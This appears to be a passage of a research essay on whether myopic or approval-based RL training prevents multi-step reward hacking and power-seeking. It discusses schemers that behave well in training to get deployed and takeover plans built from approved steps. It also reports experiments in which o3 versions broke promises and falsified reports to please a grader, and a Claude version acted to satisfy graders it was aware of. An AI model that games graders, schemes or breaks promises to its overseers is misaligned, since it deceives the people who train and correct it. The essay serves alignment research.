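Ngo asked what in the training would favour Hubinger's version. If the overseer pursues some goal, a model that predicts what the overseer would do and a model that has adopted the goal can give the same answers. Abram Demski, who also works on AI safety, objected to the label "myopic" as well. He argued that myopically imitating a Q-learner is not significantly different from Q-learning, so we learn little about the imitation's safety by calling it myopic.

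Hubinger accepted that training myopically on a Q-function is equivalent to Q-learning, but said that the resulting models might differ internally. If the Q-learner had an odd behaviour, a model imitating it would copy that behaviour, while a model that optimised the reward directly would not. Demski, Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic reasoning would be useful but doubted that myopic training would produce it.

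Demski suggested defining myopic training by its goal, which is to keep small errors in the training signal from causing huge errors in outcomes. Imitating a trusted overseer meets this standard if the errors on different questions are independent, but not if one wrong conclusion about what people value affects many other answers. Demski didn't see how to turn this into a precise definition.

### Can separate judgements add up to a dangerous plan?

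Alex Turner's argument about coordinated errors also depends on independence. He compared a reward for "Turner has a fun day" with his approval of each action, based on whether he thinks the action will lead to a fun day. An agent maximising the reward might take over the world to secure it. An agent trained on approval would learn to take over only if Turner approved of the steps along the way.

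Suppose a takeover has ten steps and Turner has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each one. If his mistakes are independent, the chance that he approves all ten is about one in ten trillion. But if, as Ngo objected, all ten approvals depend on one mistaken belief, and Turner has a 5% chance of holding it, the chance that he approves all ten is 5%.

Turner asked why mistakes should favour power-seeking in particular, since an agent can manipulate someone without gaining much power. Ngo repeated that power is useful, and Turner then realised he had been thinking of agents that reason myopically, while Ngo was discussing agents trained myopically. An agent that cares only about its next score has no reason to plan a ten-step takeover, but one that has learned to want fun days does have a reason, and may plan one even if no overseer would have approved.

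### Three policies with the same approval

Suppose that d is unavailable throughout training and the overseer scores moves by $Q^H$. Three policies could then earn identical approval by playing L and b. The first predicts the overseer's score for each move and picks the highest. The second works out where each move leads and pursues the outcome the overseer values. The third has learned the habit of going left and then choosing b. They come apart when something changes:

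| Situation | Predicts the score | Pursues the outcome | Follows habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, without d | L, b | L, b | L, b |
| The branches after L and R trade places | R, b | R, b | L, c |
| A note would persuade the overseer to score R at 7 | R, c | L, b | L, b |
| d appears, worth 10, and the overseer doesn't expect it | L, b | R, d | L, b |
| Nobody scores the moves | Unclear | L, b | L, b |

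In the fourth row, the second policy carries out a two-step plan that training never rewarded. This is good if d is a brilliant move. But without d, the recorded reward always matched the true value, so the policy may have learned to pursue the recorded reward. In that case, it would also play R and d when d is really worth −20. The overseer's low score for R would push the policy back towards L if training continued, but nothing pushes it back once training ends.

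Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive for multi-step hacks doesn't guarantee that the policy avoids them. For example, if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that its RL training never encouraged. They also write that a MONA agent with knowledge of a hack won't set it up, because its objective doesn't include returns from later actions. That is true of an agent whose only objective is its next score, but the second policy in the table has a different objective.

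*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) analyses which motives training favours. In its terms, the first policy would be a reward-seeker and the third a "kludge", a collection of narrower motives that together earn high reward. The paper also discusses feedback that, like approval, is based on judged progress towards a distant goal. A model might come to pursue that goal for its own sake, and its behaviour would then score well because the developers designed the feedback to track the goal.

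A fourth possibility is a schemer, which has some unrelated long-term goal and behaves well in training so that developers will deploy it. In Mallen and Shlegeris's model, judging the process instead of the outcome doesn't make schemers less favoured. In the tree, a schemer would play L and b for as long as it thought this kept it in use, so approval would give no warning of what it would do later.

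Some tests can separate these motives. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker accepts, even if this leads the developers to retrain it before deployment, but a model that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse. The unclear entry in the table is harder to test, but Mallen and Shlegeris think a reward-seeker would probably act on the chance that it was still in training.

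### How a score shapes a policy without becoming its goal

In the policy gradient update, approval only sets the size and direction of the change to the policy's parameters. Nothing in the formula makes the policy want approval. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) develops this point for policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. In one example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot has been attending to the rubbish, so the reward strengthens the computations that find it and pick it up, but doesn't automatically make the robot want someone to press the button.

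In the essay, an agent counts as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not favour such agents in particular, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things.

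Others disagree about how far this extends. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The choice of algorithm clearly matters when an agent is trained on approval. TAMER and Christiano's approval-directed agents are score predictors by design, whereas COACH adjusts a policy directly and could produce any of the three policies in the table.

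Writing later on the website TurnTrout, Turner stood by the essay's central claims but judged reward optimisation more likely than before. The original argument assumed that an agent would form other motives before it understood what reward was. Language models have read about reward before RL begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can reinforce. Turner still predicts that ordinary RL won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and cites an experiment in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to lead a model gradually towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

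Varied training may favour general motives over habits. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a model with no suitable habit for a new task can still score well if it can work out what the task rewards, and that training then strengthens this kind of reasoning. The idea, which *Physics of RL* formalises, requires that lessons learned in one environment transfer to others. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one narrow motive for each may be enough. A model whose overseer judges many different tasks might learn a separate habit for each task, or it might learn to model the overseer, which works for all of them.

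### Evidence that models reason about their graders

A policy that predicts scores should change its behavior when its beliefs about which actions score well change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a training run for capability, with no safety training.

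The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They did not put these preferences in the prompt because a model might then recognise the test. They gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because, in early trials, models that learned what one authority wanted often assumed the others wanted it too.

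In one coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, and then either keep its word or break it to finish the job. The late version broke its promise far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
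| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version showed a similarly large gap in a second test, which involved falsifying reports. The researchers also instilled beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, though the increase varied and was small or uncertain on some tests. The models' choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between authorities other than the grader, which makes it less likely that the late version had simply become more responsive to anything it read.

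This is strong evidence that RL can make a model act on what it thinks will score well, but weaker evidence about planning. Using the grader's preferred quotation marks takes a single step, and a myopically trained score predictor would do the same. The promise task comes closer to testing for a plan. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version decides, before promising anything, to make the promise and then break it. Under MONA, training would give the promise no credit for the finished task.

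In 2026, Anthropic researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text to study a version of Claude Mythos 5 that differed from the released one. In coding environments where they thought AI graders could be exploited, the model often represented internally that it would be graded, usually without mentioning this in its visible reasoning. Most of this awareness was passive, but sometimes the model seemed to be choosing its actions to satisfy the grader. Both kinds became more common during training. The tool's translations can include fabricated details, but a second method based on the model's internal activity gave broadly consistent results.

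The researchers then suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, so at least some of these behaviours depended on its awareness of the grader. The suppression mostly changed how the model presented its work, and the researchers saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

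The same experiments suggest that habits also play a part. Making training prompts look more like real use made the three behaviours less common but reduced awareness of the grader only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also have been triggering the behaviours. The model may therefore combine the first and third policies in the table, predicting the score in some respects and following learned habits in others.

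A human overseer may also affect a model differently than an automated grader does. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes an experiment that shifted a model's internal activity between representing an automated grader and a human one. As the title states, shifting it towards the automated grader made the model less aligned. Results from models trained mainly with automated graders may therefore not apply to models trained on a person's approval.

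None of these experiments compares myopic training with ordinary RL, so they can't show whether training on approval makes planning less likely. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with each method, and give both a new two-step exploit after training. If the myopically trained copy took the first step to get the result of the second, it would have learned to plan for outcomes even though no update had credited an action with a later reward.
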